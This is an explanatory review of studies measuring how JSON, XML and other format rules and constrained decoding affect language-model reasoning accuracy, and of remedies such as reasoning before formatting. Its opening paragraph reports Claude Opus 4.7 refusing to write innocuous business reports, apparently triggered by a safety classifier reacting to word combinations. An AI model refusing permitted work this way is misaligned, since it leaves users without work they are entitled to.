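In Arize's rerun, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to write some of the business reports, and it refused more often as the list of required words grew, even when the words were innocuous. Arize attributes this to a safety classifier that reacts to certain combinations of words, which a longer list is more likely to contain. A long system prompt could cause refusals in the same way, even if it contains no rules about safety.

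## Do JSON and other format rules lower reasoning accuracy?

Format rules often lower reasoning accuracy in open models, usually by a few points. The much larger drops in early tests came partly from poor prompts and partly from answers that the scoring software could not read. Some newer commercial models lose no accuracy on average under a simple format, but it is unclear whether the strongest models are unaffected on very hard problems.

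### The 2024 results

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary text with JSON, XML (which marks each field with tags) and YAML (which relies on line breaks and indentation). They tested five models on four classification tasks and three reasoning tasks: GSM8K, Last Letter Concatenation, and Shuffled Objects, in which the model tracks where things end up after a series of swaps. The schema had separate fields for reasoning and the answer. They averaged each score over nine combinations of prompt wording.

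The table shows accuracy for text answers and then for JSON answers, with the format specified in the prompt but not enforced. DDXPlus is a classification task in which the model chooses a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases.

| Model | GSM8K | Last Letter | Shuffled Objects | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% → 89.2% | 65.4% → 77.0% | 58.2% → 65.1% | 41.6% → 60.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% → 49.3% | 56.7% → 25.2% | 20.4% → 20.9% | 44.1% → 55.5% |
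| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% → 23.4% | 57.7% → 56.7% | 36.6% → 49.3% | 33.8% → 52.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% → 48.9% | 70.1% → 28.0% | 27.0% → 15.7% | 12.0% → 23.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% → 84.2% | 56.8% → 39.0% | 49.4% → 50.5% | 22.9% → 53.0% |

JSON lowered accuracy in ten of the fifteen reasoning comparisons, twice by more than 40 points. No format was consistently better than the others, although GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 31.5 points on GSM8K with XML and only 2.7 with YAML.

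JSON often improved classification, raising accuracy in 13 of the 20 comparisons, including all five on DDXPlus. Tam and colleagues suggest that a format prevents mistakes in selecting an answer by narrowing the choices. They add that text answers may be harder to parse, in which case part of the gain comes from the scoring. On a task about recognizing stereotypes, however, JSON lowered the scores of four of the five models.

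Claude 3 Haiku's 63-point drop on GSM8K, the largest in the table, came mostly from unreadable JSON. The software could not parse 60% of the model's JSON answers. If those answers would otherwise have been right as often as its text answers, they account for about 52 of the 63 points. But parsing failures can't explain every drop. Llama 3 8B lost 42 points on Last Letter, where only 0.15% of its JSON answers were unreadable.

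Some of the drops also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 25.2% on Last Letter, with a standard deviation of 29.1 points across the nine combinations.

Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a setting that makes the model's output valid JSON. Scores on Last Letter fell to 1.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. They found that every GPT-3.5 Turbo response put the answer before the reasoning. Because a model writes its output in order, the reasoning came too late to affect the answer. The test therefore compared answers with and without chain of thought, and is weak evidence about the effect of JSON itself.

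### Were the prompts to blame?

In November 2024, .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt argues that the prompts were not comparable and that structured output improves performance when the prompt is good. The company stands to gain from that conclusion, but several of the criticisms are easy to verify.

Kurt found that one of the JSON-mode prompts for Llama 3 8B included only the instruction that the model "must use the tool". It didn't mention JSON, name any tool or specify the fields, but the prompt for text answers specified the layout of the response. Kurt also examined how Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers from text. On one set of recorded Last Letter responses, accuracy was 35% with a search for the exact phrase in the prompt, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible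 search, so the extraction method alone could change the text baseline by 26 points.

These criticisms apply less to the results in the table above, where the prompts did name the format and the fields and used the same template as the text prompts. Poor JSON-mode prompts can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points on GSM8K when the prompt simply asked for JSON.

Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with a rewritten prompt, a worked example and a schema that put the reasoning before the answer. For Last Letter, the reasoning field allowed up to 250 characters, which is enough for a puzzle with four names. Constrained decoding raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter and from 41% to 44% on Shuffled Objects.

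The improvement is too small to support Kurt's claim. Last Letter has 150 questions, so the four-point gain is six more correct answers, and an unpaired difference like this has a standard error of about five points. The baseline is also a problem, because Kurt's "unstructured" prompt for Last Letter asked for JSON too. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding constrained decoding to a JSON request, and leaves out any accuracy lost to the request itself.

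Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed the same problem with the GSM8K prompts and rewrote the baselines for both tasks to ask for plain text. Llama 3 8B did about as well with constrained JSON as without it, scoring 79.5% with JSON and 80.0% without on GSM8K, 78.0% and 74.0% on Last Letter, and 43.9% and 42.7% on Shuffled Objects. For this model, Kurt was right that a better prompt removes the loss.

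The result didn't hold for GPT-4o-mini. Its scores on GSM8K and Last Letter hardly changed, but on Shuffled Objects a JSON schema lowered its accuracy from 95.1% to 89.8%. When Castillo added three worked examples to the prompts, the drop was much larger, from 92.7% to 65.9%. The percentages imply a test of 246 questions, so the smaller drop is a little over two standard errors and the larger one nearly eight. Castillo could not close the gap by adjusting the prompts.

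Fan later found a similar result with a much longer schema. On a seven-object version of the task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell 24 points under JSON, while GPT-4o and two Claude models stayed within one point of their baselines. So the early results exaggerated how much JSON lowers accuracy, but better prompts do not always prevent the drop.

### No effect in 43 of 48 scenarios

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on eight tasks, including GSM8K, Last Letter, Shuffled Objects, credit decisions and programming. They matched the prompts by converting one template into JSON, XML and YAML, and every version required the reasoning before the answer. They report that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

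The team also varied the persona in the system prompt and sorted the results into causal diagrams by whether the format, the persona, both or neither affected the answers. But because the researchers chose the format, an ordinary paired test is enough to show whether it made a difference. They ran McNemar's test for each persona and combined the results.

The number 48 is misleading. There were 24 combinations of task and format, and Yuan and colleagues counted each one twice, first with a significance threshold of 0.05 and then with a threshold of 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the format had a significant effect in two of the 24:

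- JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5% (p = 0.030).
- YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7% (p = 0.039).

The only additional result at the looser threshold is a drop from 83.1% to 79.1% on the programming task under YAML (p = 0.051). With 24 tests, one or two would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance, so there is no good evidence here that format affected GPT-4o.

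Failing to find a statistically significant effect is weaker evidence than showing that there was none. On OpsEval, a test of computer operations, JSON raised GPT-4o's score from 25.0% to 33.0%. Yuan and colleagues count this as no causal impact because p was 0.179. An eight-point change would matter to a developer, but the test was evidently too small to tell whether it was real.

Several tasks were also easy for the model, which scored at least 94% on GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects when answering in text. Fan tested the same model on GSM8K and also found little change, with a two-point gain under JSON. But GPT-4o lost about 12 points on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 10.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Fan's schema was much longer than the two fields that Yuan and colleagues used, so question difficulty may not be the only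 reason for the difference.

Yuan and colleagues found that other models varied in their sensitivity to output format. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient. Among small models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, 7 of 24 results showed a causal effect of format.

### The cost in ten newer models

In the broadest measurement, Lee and colleagues tested six open models and four commercial ones in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They used GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the solver uses clues to work out who has which attribute. For each format, they wrote three prompts that included a formal grammar, worked examples or both.

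The table shows the change in accuracy from freeform output, in percentage points, for models running without constrained decoding or a separate thinking phase. Each task column shows the average across the four formats.

| Model | Freeform accuracy | GPQA | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −5.4 | −6.3 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −4.0 | −5.7 | −10.3 | −6.6 |
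| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −2.2 | −4.3 | +3.8 | −0.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 67.7% | −4.4 | −4.5 | −1.7 | −3.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | +2.6 | −6.5 | −6.4 | −3.4 |
| Nemotron3-nano | 56.2% | −5.1 | −10.4 | +0.7 | −4.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −2.8 | −1.7 | −11.0 | −5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | −1.4 | −1.5 | +10.4 | +2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | −0.9 | +3.2 | +5.3 | +2.5 |

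All six open models lost accuracy on average, and each lost at least four points on MATH-500. On these models, Lee and colleagues ran 144 McNemar tests, half of them with constrained decoding. The tests found 76 significant changes, and 72 of those were losses, far more than chance would produce. Losses were common with and without constrained decoding, so constrained decoding can't be their main cause.

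Most of the significant losses were on MATH-500 (40 of 48 tests) and ZebraLogic (26 of 48). Only 7 of the 48 GPQA tests were significant in either direction. But the open models' average loss without constrained decoding was almost the same on GPQA (3.2 points) as on ZebraLogic (3.4). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions and the ZebraLogic set has 500, so a loss of the same size is harder to detect on GPQA.

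The differences between formats were modest. Averaged over the open models and all three tasks, JSON lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, LaTeX by 4.7, XML by 4.2 and Markdown by 2.9. The order changed from one model and task to another, so Markdown's smaller average loss is a poor reason to expect it to lower accuracy the least in a particular application.

Some of the largest losses came from a single version of the prompt. Nemotron3-nano lost an average of 14.2 points on MATH-500 in XML across prompt versions. It lost 44.9 points with worked examples but no grammar, lost 1.4 with the grammar alone, and gained 3.7 with both. A developer who saw only the average might give up on XML when a different prompt would have solved the problem.

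### Does the format also affect writing?

Lee and colleagues also asked five models to complete 500 open-ended writing tasks in LaTeX, and a judge model, GPT-5.2, rated the quality. Scores were 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100 lower than for freeform writing, and GPT-5-nano lost the least.

Scores were still 4.0 to 16.1 points lower after the markup was removed. The loss shrank by more than two points in only one model, from 13.7 to 10.1. These results come from one judge and one format, and don't show whether a short text field in JSON would have the same effect.

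### When structure helps

The gains in the table have several causes, most of which have more to do with problems in the freeform answers than with benefits of a format. SmolLM3-3B, for example, scored 22.9% on GPQA in freeform, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A model scoring that low can gain just by giving a valid answer more often.

OLMo3.1-32B scored higher on ZebraLogic with a format because it guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its freeform responses. A required reasoning field prevented this. When Lee and colleagues excluded those responses, three of the model's four gains disappeared or became losses.

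Nemotron3-nano began its freeform answers to the logic puzzles with a table, which it filled in before working through the clues, and its early mistakes affected the rest of the answer. When it answered in JSON, it wrote out its reasoning in sequence first, and its accuracy rose by 8.4 points.

The gains of GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on ZebraLogic look more like a real benefit. For each model, Lee and colleagues examined 100 puzzles that it had solved only with a format. Most of the freeform failures were reasoning errors, such as concluding that the wrong person owned an object, which suggests that the template helped the models apply the clues more reliably.

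But asking the model to reason might have worked as well as a template. The structured prompts required a reasoning field and the freeform prompt contained only the task, so the difference between their results combines any harm from the format with any benefit from being told to reason. If the freeform prompt had also asked for reasoning, the gains from structure might have been smaller and some of the losses larger.

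The claim that newer commercial models lose no accuracy under format rules fits Claude Haiku 4.5 better than GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose slightly on all three tasks. GPT-5.4-nano's average gain of 2.5 points came entirely from ZebraLogic, and it lost about 1.5 points on GPQA and MATH-500, less than most of the open models lost.

### Are stronger models immune?

In the table, more capable models didn't consistently hold up better under format rules. Qwen3-32B had a higher freeform average than GPT-5-nano but lost slightly more. GPT-5.4-nano had a lower freeform average than OLMo3.1-32B and gained 2.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on structured output could explain why the newer commercial models are more resistant, but they can't check this because the companies don't publish their training methods.

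Training a model for one format may not help it with another. When Lee and colleagues turned on constrained decoding, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 2.2 points in JSON but fell by 59.4 points in XML. In XML, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder about solving the problem instead of solving it.

JSON can also lower a model's accuracy in one experiment and not in another. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues, but on 100 of the hardest MATH problems Fan found that JSON lowered its score from 88.7% to 52.5%. Nearly half of its JSON answers had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, the same as in *The Format Tax*, it scored 84.0% with JSON, which reduced the loss from 36.2 points to 4.7. Fan's long schema may explain the remaining loss, since Haiku lost no accuracy with a simple one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored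 about 89% with and without the long schema in the original runs.

Fan argues that format rules lower accuracy when a problem already takes most of a model's capacity, and that strong models seem unaffected only because the tests are too easy for them. Fan checked this by running Opus 4.7 with the long JSON schema on AIME, GPQA Diamond and 500 mathematics problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. On AIME, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%.

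| Benchmark | Questions | Right only without JSON | Right only with JSON | Change (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 133 | 10 | 3 | −5.3 | 0.092 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 17 | 9 | −4.0 | 0.169 |
| AIME and GPQA together | 331 | 27 | 12 | −4.5 | 0.024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 41 | 40 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| All three together | 831 | 68 | 52 | −1.9 | 0.17 |

The AIME and GPQA results are significant only when combined, and Fan labels that analysis exploratory and post hoc. A p-value is hard to interpret when a researcher decides which results to combine after seeing them. Including Humanity's Last Exam raises the combined p-value to 0.17.

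On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus lost 41 correct answers and gained 40 when it had to use JSON. That looks like ordinary variation between runs, though it is also compatible with a real loss of up to about four points. Fan leaves this exam out because Opus solved only 28.8% of the problems even without JSON, arguing that most were too hard for a format to make a difference. This is reasonable for the problems Opus never solves, but it solved about 144 without JSON, so it had plenty of correct answers to lose.

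The AIME result also fits Fan's explanation poorly. Fan considers structured output safe when a model scores above 90% without it, yet Opus's score fell from 96.2%. Either the rule fails for this model or some of the drop is due to chance.

The Opus results also lack the prose control that Fan used for weaker models, so even a confirmed five-point drop could come partly from the extra work the JSON prompt requires.

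A moderately larger test could settle the question. In the combined AIME and GPQA results, about 12% of answers changed between right and wrong. At that rate, a test would need roughly 450 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.5-point drop. The questions would have to challenge the model without being so hard that it fails most of them. Fan notes that there is no public mathematics benchmark on which Opus 4.7 scores between 50% and 70%, the range where the theory predicts the largest losses.

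Format can also change a model's answers to questions that have no right or wrong answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated an experiment that used open requests such as "Name a tree", this time asking for structured replies. The models' answers became less varied. Their average surprisal, which measures how uncommon an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, and the shifts were clearest among the models that usually gave the most distinctive answers. A developer who uses JSON to collect ideas may therefore get a narrower range, even if the format doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

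## Why does asking for a format lower accuracy?

A format request can lower accuracy even without software that blocks tokens to enforce it, because the request changes how much a model reasons and where the reasoning appears in its output. In the largest test, the request caused most of the loss and enforcement added less. But enforcement caused some of the biggest individual losses, and one of the most striking results came mostly from answers that hit a length limit.

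### How constrained decoding distorts the output

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

q(x | prefix) = p(x | prefix) / Z if x is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the model's probability for token x after the text so far, q is the token's probability after blocking, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. A token is allowed if at least one valid output could still follow it. The distortion arises because the formula leaves out how likely the model is to write any of those valid outputs.

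*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose the only valid outputs are 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1, and suppose the model assigns every five-digit string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. With constrained decoding, the model still starts with 0 half the time, because 0 is allowed, and the software then forces four more zeros. So 00000 appears half the time, and each of the other strings only about 3% of the time.

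Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and also tried it on a real model. When they asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. When they restricted it to the 17 valid strings, its answer ended in 1 only 30% of the time, because it often started with 0 and then had to write 00000.

Grammar-aligned decoding is their name for sampling that keeps the outputs valid without changing their relative probabilities. It weights each token by the chance that the model would go on to write something valid:

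q\*(x | prefix) ∝ p(x | prefix) × c(prefix, x)

In the example, c is 1/16 after a first 0, since only one of the 16 equally likely continuations is valid. After a first 1, c is 1. The weights are therefore 1/32 and 1/2, a ratio of 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17.

For a real model, c depends on every possible continuation, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Park and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called ASAp, which starts as ordinary constrained decoding. After each sample, it records how much probability the blocked tokens had and uses this to correct later samples. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that ASAp still draws each sample by constrained decoding, which distorts the sample, and proposes an exact method. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict the correction. With this correction, the output was on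 average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than with ordinary constrained decoding, by a standard measure of divergence, and generation took at most 25% longer.

ASAp's more faithful distribution doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems, most of them small programming tasks. On one problem, ASAp found a correct solution 1,588 times and ordinary constrained decoding only 12 times, but on another, ASAp found one 69 times and the ordinary method 363 times. They conclude that ASAp has "no strong effect on solving downstream tasks", partly because it often converges too slowly.

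No method of this kind can produce an answer that the schema excludes. Suppose a field accepts only whole numbers and the model is about to write 3/4. Constrained decoding allows the 3 and blocks the slash, so the field may end up containing 3. Grammar-aligned decoding would make 3 less likely, but it couldn't produce 3/4 either.

### The request or the enforcement?

In *The Format Tax*, Lee and colleagues tested how much of the loss comes from enforcing the format. They gave six open models the same prompt asking for a format, with and without constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. If blocking tokens were the main problem, most of the loss would disappear without constrained decoding.

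Asking for a format without enforcing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. The effect appeared with the request alone in 36 of these, and only under enforcement in the other three.

Averaged over all versions of the prompt, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Freeform accuracy was 61.5%. Correct answers counted even when the output was invalid, so syntax errors can't explain the loss.

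But results varied widely around the average. With JSON on MATH-500, the six models lost an average of 6.6 points without enforcement and 11.0 with it. SmolLM3-3B's loss nearly doubled, from 11.9 points to 22.8. Enforcement helped Nemotron3-nano with LaTeX, cutting its loss on the same benchmark from 24.7 points to 4.2.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models and reached the opposite conclusion, that enforcing a format causes a larger loss than asking for it. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, which the paper describes as a noisy result.

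The Llama result doesn't hold for every task. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared asking for JSON with enforcing a schema, using agents that process orders. Llama-3.1-8B got the content of the order right 31.7% of the time when asked for JSON and 36.0% with enforcement, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.117). Enforcement changed the other three models' scores by between −1.7 and +2.0 points. A developer therefore can't predict from the model alone how enforcement will affect accuracy, and needs to test it on their own task and schema.

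### When enforcement causes a collapse

The clearest case of enforcement lowering accuracy is GPT-5.4-nano on MATH-500, where its score fell 59.4 points when XML was enforced but only 2.7 points when the prompt merely asked for XML. In the formats where its accuracy collapsed, its answers shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90 as placeholders replaced calculations.

The effect of XML enforcement varies by model. With the same prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model on structured output mainly in JSON, which would explain why enforced JSON did no harm. *GrammarRL* (2026) provides some indirect support, since training a model to work within a given grammar raised its performance under constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks. A poor fit between the model and the grammar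 can therefore cause at least part of the accuracy lost to enforcement.

A grammar can also accidentally block useful text. The XML grammar in *The Format Tax* bars the characters < and > from the reasoning field because they mark tags, so a model can't write x > 0 in the usual way. Lee and colleagues don't measure whether this affected accuracy, though GPT-5-nano evidently coped with it.

### Do formats cut the reasoning short?

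If most of the accuracy loss comes from the request for a format, that request must change what the model writes. Lee and colleagues compared the lengths of about 110,000 pairs of freeform and structured answers. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of the pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

Among questions that the model had answered correctly in freeform, the structured answer was wrong least often when the two answers were about the same length. It was wrong more than 40% of the time when it was much shorter or much longer than the freeform answer. The pattern was nearly identical with and without enforcement, and it appeared in all six models.

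Lee and colleagues conclude that asking for a format compresses or redirects the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but question difficulty could produce the same pattern. Models tend to write more on hard problems, so the length has more room to change, and they are also more likely to get a hard problem wrong on a second attempt.

Many of the answers probably changed for reasons unrelated to the format. When the format was requested but not enforced, 24.1% of the correct freeform answers became wrong, a loss of roughly 15 points of accuracy. Overall accuracy fell by only about four points, so the models must have gained about ten points on questions they had answered wrong in freeform. The experiment used one answer per question at temperature 1, where a model's answers vary from run to run. Repeating the freeform prompt would have shown how many answers change even when the format stays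 the same.

### The same content in prose

A format prompt often asks for extra work as well as a format. To separate the two, Fan compared the long JSON schema, which the paper calls "heavy", with the prompt that asks for the same content in prose. These are average accuracies over three runs on 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH:

| Model | Freeform, step by step | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON schema |
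|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra work seems to have lowered accuracy by about eight points for both Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and JSON seems to have lowered it by another 28 points for Haiku and 19 for GPT-4o-mini. XML gave similar results, at 58.7% for Haiku and 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini, so the loss isn't specific to JSON's syntax.

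For Haiku, however, most of the apparent cost of JSON came from the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Of the 49 JSON answers that the limit cut off, 45 were wrong. Accuracy recovered when Fan allowed longer answers:

| Haiku 4.5 | Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeform | 2,048 | 0% | 88.7% |
| Heavy JSON | 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| Heavy JSON | 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| Heavy JSON | 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

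With the highest limit, Haiku did slightly better in JSON than it had in detailed prose. The comparison isn't exact, because Fan doesn't report running the prose prompt with that limit, but these results give no good evidence that JSON itself lowered Haiku's accuracy. The remaining 4.7-point gap from the freeform baseline could come entirely from the extra work.

Lee and colleagues found no drop in accuracy from the format for the same model, probably because of the higher limit and a simpler schema. Their schema had only two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. With a similar schema in Fan's tests, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% with freeform output in the same set of runs.

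GPT-4o-mini's lower accuracy in JSON is the best evidence in Fan's study that a format can interfere with reasoning. None of its answers reached the token limit, and raising the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens changed its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Its median answer was also longer in JSON than in freeform, at 852 tokens compared with 752. Much of the JSON text went into fields other than the solution, but GPT-4o-mini still did 19 points better with the detailed prose prompt, which asked for the same content (p = 0.001).

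### Room for reasoning

Fan also varied the schema but kept the problems the same. The answer-only schema had a single field for the final number. The light schema added a reasoning field, and the medium one divided the work into an approach and a list of steps.

| Model | Freeform | Answer only | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% |
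| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 47.1% | 36.3% |

No model lost more than a point with the light schema, so JSON did little harm as long as the model could reason in one free-text field. Accuracy fell as the schema became more elaborate, especially for GPT-4o-mini. Fan acknowledges that the number of fields, the nesting and the prompt length all increased together, so the result doesn't show which one lowered accuracy. Haiku's drop under the heavy schema again came mostly from truncation.

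GPT-4o's score of 17% with the answer-only schema has a simpler cause. A language model works out a long problem by writing intermediate steps and using them to write later ones. The prompt told the model to respond with only the answer in JSON, which left no place for those steps. The other three models' high scores are harder to explain. Fan requested this schema but didn't enforce it, so those models may have written out their reasoning anyway.

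Forced function calling lowered accuracy even more. In function calling, a model fills in the arguments of a function for other software to run. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to respond with a function call, the model wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When the call was optional, the model made one for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. With a setting that guaranteed valid JSON but imposed no schema, it scored 51%, not significantly below its freeform score.

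The order of the fields matters for the same reason. If the answer comes first, as it did in GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON-mode responses in tests by Tam and colleagues, any reasoning comes too late to affect it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) identifies the same problem in longer prompts that tell a model to give its conclusion first. A developer can miss this problem because the schema still includes a reasoning field.

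### A theorem about short answers

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently restrictive format limits the problems a language model can solve. If a grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to produce its answer in one step, and its fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute in that step.

Earlier work had shown that a constant-depth circuit of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, can reproduce such a step. The problems that these circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Banerjee and colleagues extend the earlier result to any grammar with a finite number of possible outputs. A model restricted to such a grammar can therefore solve only those yes-or-no problems that are in TC⁰.

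Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links is probably outside TC⁰. It is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that contains TC⁰, so it lies outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are equal, which most experts doubt. A model that can write intermediate steps doesn't face the same limit, because for any step-by-step computation, some model can carry it out by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues show that this remains true under constrained decoding if the grammar allows suitable reasoning before the answer.

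The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, deterministic output and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It concerns what a model can do on inputs of every length, so we can't use it to predict how many points a particular model will lose on MATH-500. The second half of the argument proves only that a suitable model exists, and a trained model may not be one.

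The theorem's most important assumption is that the grammar allows a finite number of outputs, which is true of an answer-only schema with a fixed set of options but not of a schema with an unlimited text field. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to grammars with infinitely many outputs. The theorem therefore supports the explanation for accuracy losses when a schema leaves no room for reasoning, but it doesn't explain why open models lost accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, where every schema had a reasoning field.

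Experiments with nine models suggest that preventing a model from reasoning before it answers lowers accuracy more than blocking tokens does. The models answered questions from GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems with variables in place of numbers. When they answered directly, their average accuracy was 27.0% without a grammar restricting their output and 28.3% with one. When they could reason freely first, it was 31.6%, even though many of those answers contained syntax errors.

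Enforcing a format can improve accuracy when a correct answer has to be valid code. On FOLIO, where models translate ordinary sentences into formal logic, the enforced grammar let them reason in comments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.4% with enforcement and 32.0% when it reasoned freely without it. With enforcement, the share of its formulas that a logic program could read rose from 57% to 86%.

### Does JSON compete with reasoning?

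None of this explains GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy under the heavy schema, which left plenty of room for reasoning. Fan's explanation is "capacity competition", in which formatting uses capacity that a model near its limit needs for the problem. To write valid JSON, a model has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks, field order and data types while it reasons.

Some results fit this idea. In a regression on 4,772 answers from four models, JSON lowered accuracy significantly less for models that did well on other hard benchmarks (p = 0.004). The relationship was stronger when Fan replaced Haiku's truncated result with the one from the higher token limit. JSON also lowered accuracy only slightly on GSM8K, whose problems are easy for all four models.

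But Fan doesn't measure capacity directly. Haiku and Sonnet had almost the same freeform accuracy on the hard MATH problems, yet only Haiku did much worse in JSON. Fan explains this by Sonnet's need for far fewer tokens. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. A model that writes seven times as much is also far more likely to hit a token limit, so the difference in length supports truncation as an explanation at least as well as it supports capacity competition.

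The loss isn't always larger on harder tasks. With JSON, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 24 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects, but by only 8 on a set of logic puzzles. The logic puzzles were the harder task, with a freeform accuracy of 79% compared with 90% for the shuffled objects, so they should have had the larger drop if JSON does the most damage near a model's limit.

Fan also classified the errors on 81 problems that models solved in freeform but missed in heavy JSON. Haiku most often left out part of the reasoning (20 of 35 cases), while GPT-4o most often made arithmetic errors (12 of 21). Fan interprets the omissions as the model stopping its work early to fill in the remaining fields. Truncation could produce similar omissions, and about half of Haiku's answers in the main test were truncated.

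Models may also be worse at writing mathematical solutions in deeply nested JSON because they have probably seen far more of them in prose. Fan tested only commercial models whose internal activations are not public, so the study can't show whether JSON disrupts the computation itself. The study has a single author, and no other group has repeated its heavy-schema experiments.

Sonnet's score with the heavy schema fell from 93% to 60% and 63% on later reruns, which weakens the evidence that strong models are unaffected. Fan believes the provider changed how it served the model, but the format could still have contributed to the drop. For example, if the change made Sonnet's answers longer, a 2,048-token limit would have affected the heavy schema first, which would explain why scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan doesn't report how many answers in the rerun reached the limit.

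## What removes these costs?

A model recovers most of the accuracy it loses to an output format if it works out its answer before formatting it. Developers can avoid the losses a persona causes by leaving it out where it doesn't help. Over-refusal is harder to fix, because remedies can also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

A developer can separate the reasoning from the formatting in three ways:

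- With two calls, the model first answers in ordinary text without being told about any format. A second prompt then repeats the task, supplies that answer and asks for it in the required format.
- With extended thinking, the prompt asks for the format from the start, but the model writes out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before the visible answer.
- With delayed formatting, a single prompt tells the model to solve the problem in ordinary text, write a separator and then give the solution in JSON.

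Lee and colleagues tested two calls and extended thinking on six open models, comparing each with a single call that asked for the same format without extended thinking. Making two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly lowered it in 2, about as many as chance would produce. The average gain was 6.8 points. Extended thinking raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average, improving 43 combinations but making 11 worse, 8 of them on the ZebraLogic puzzles.

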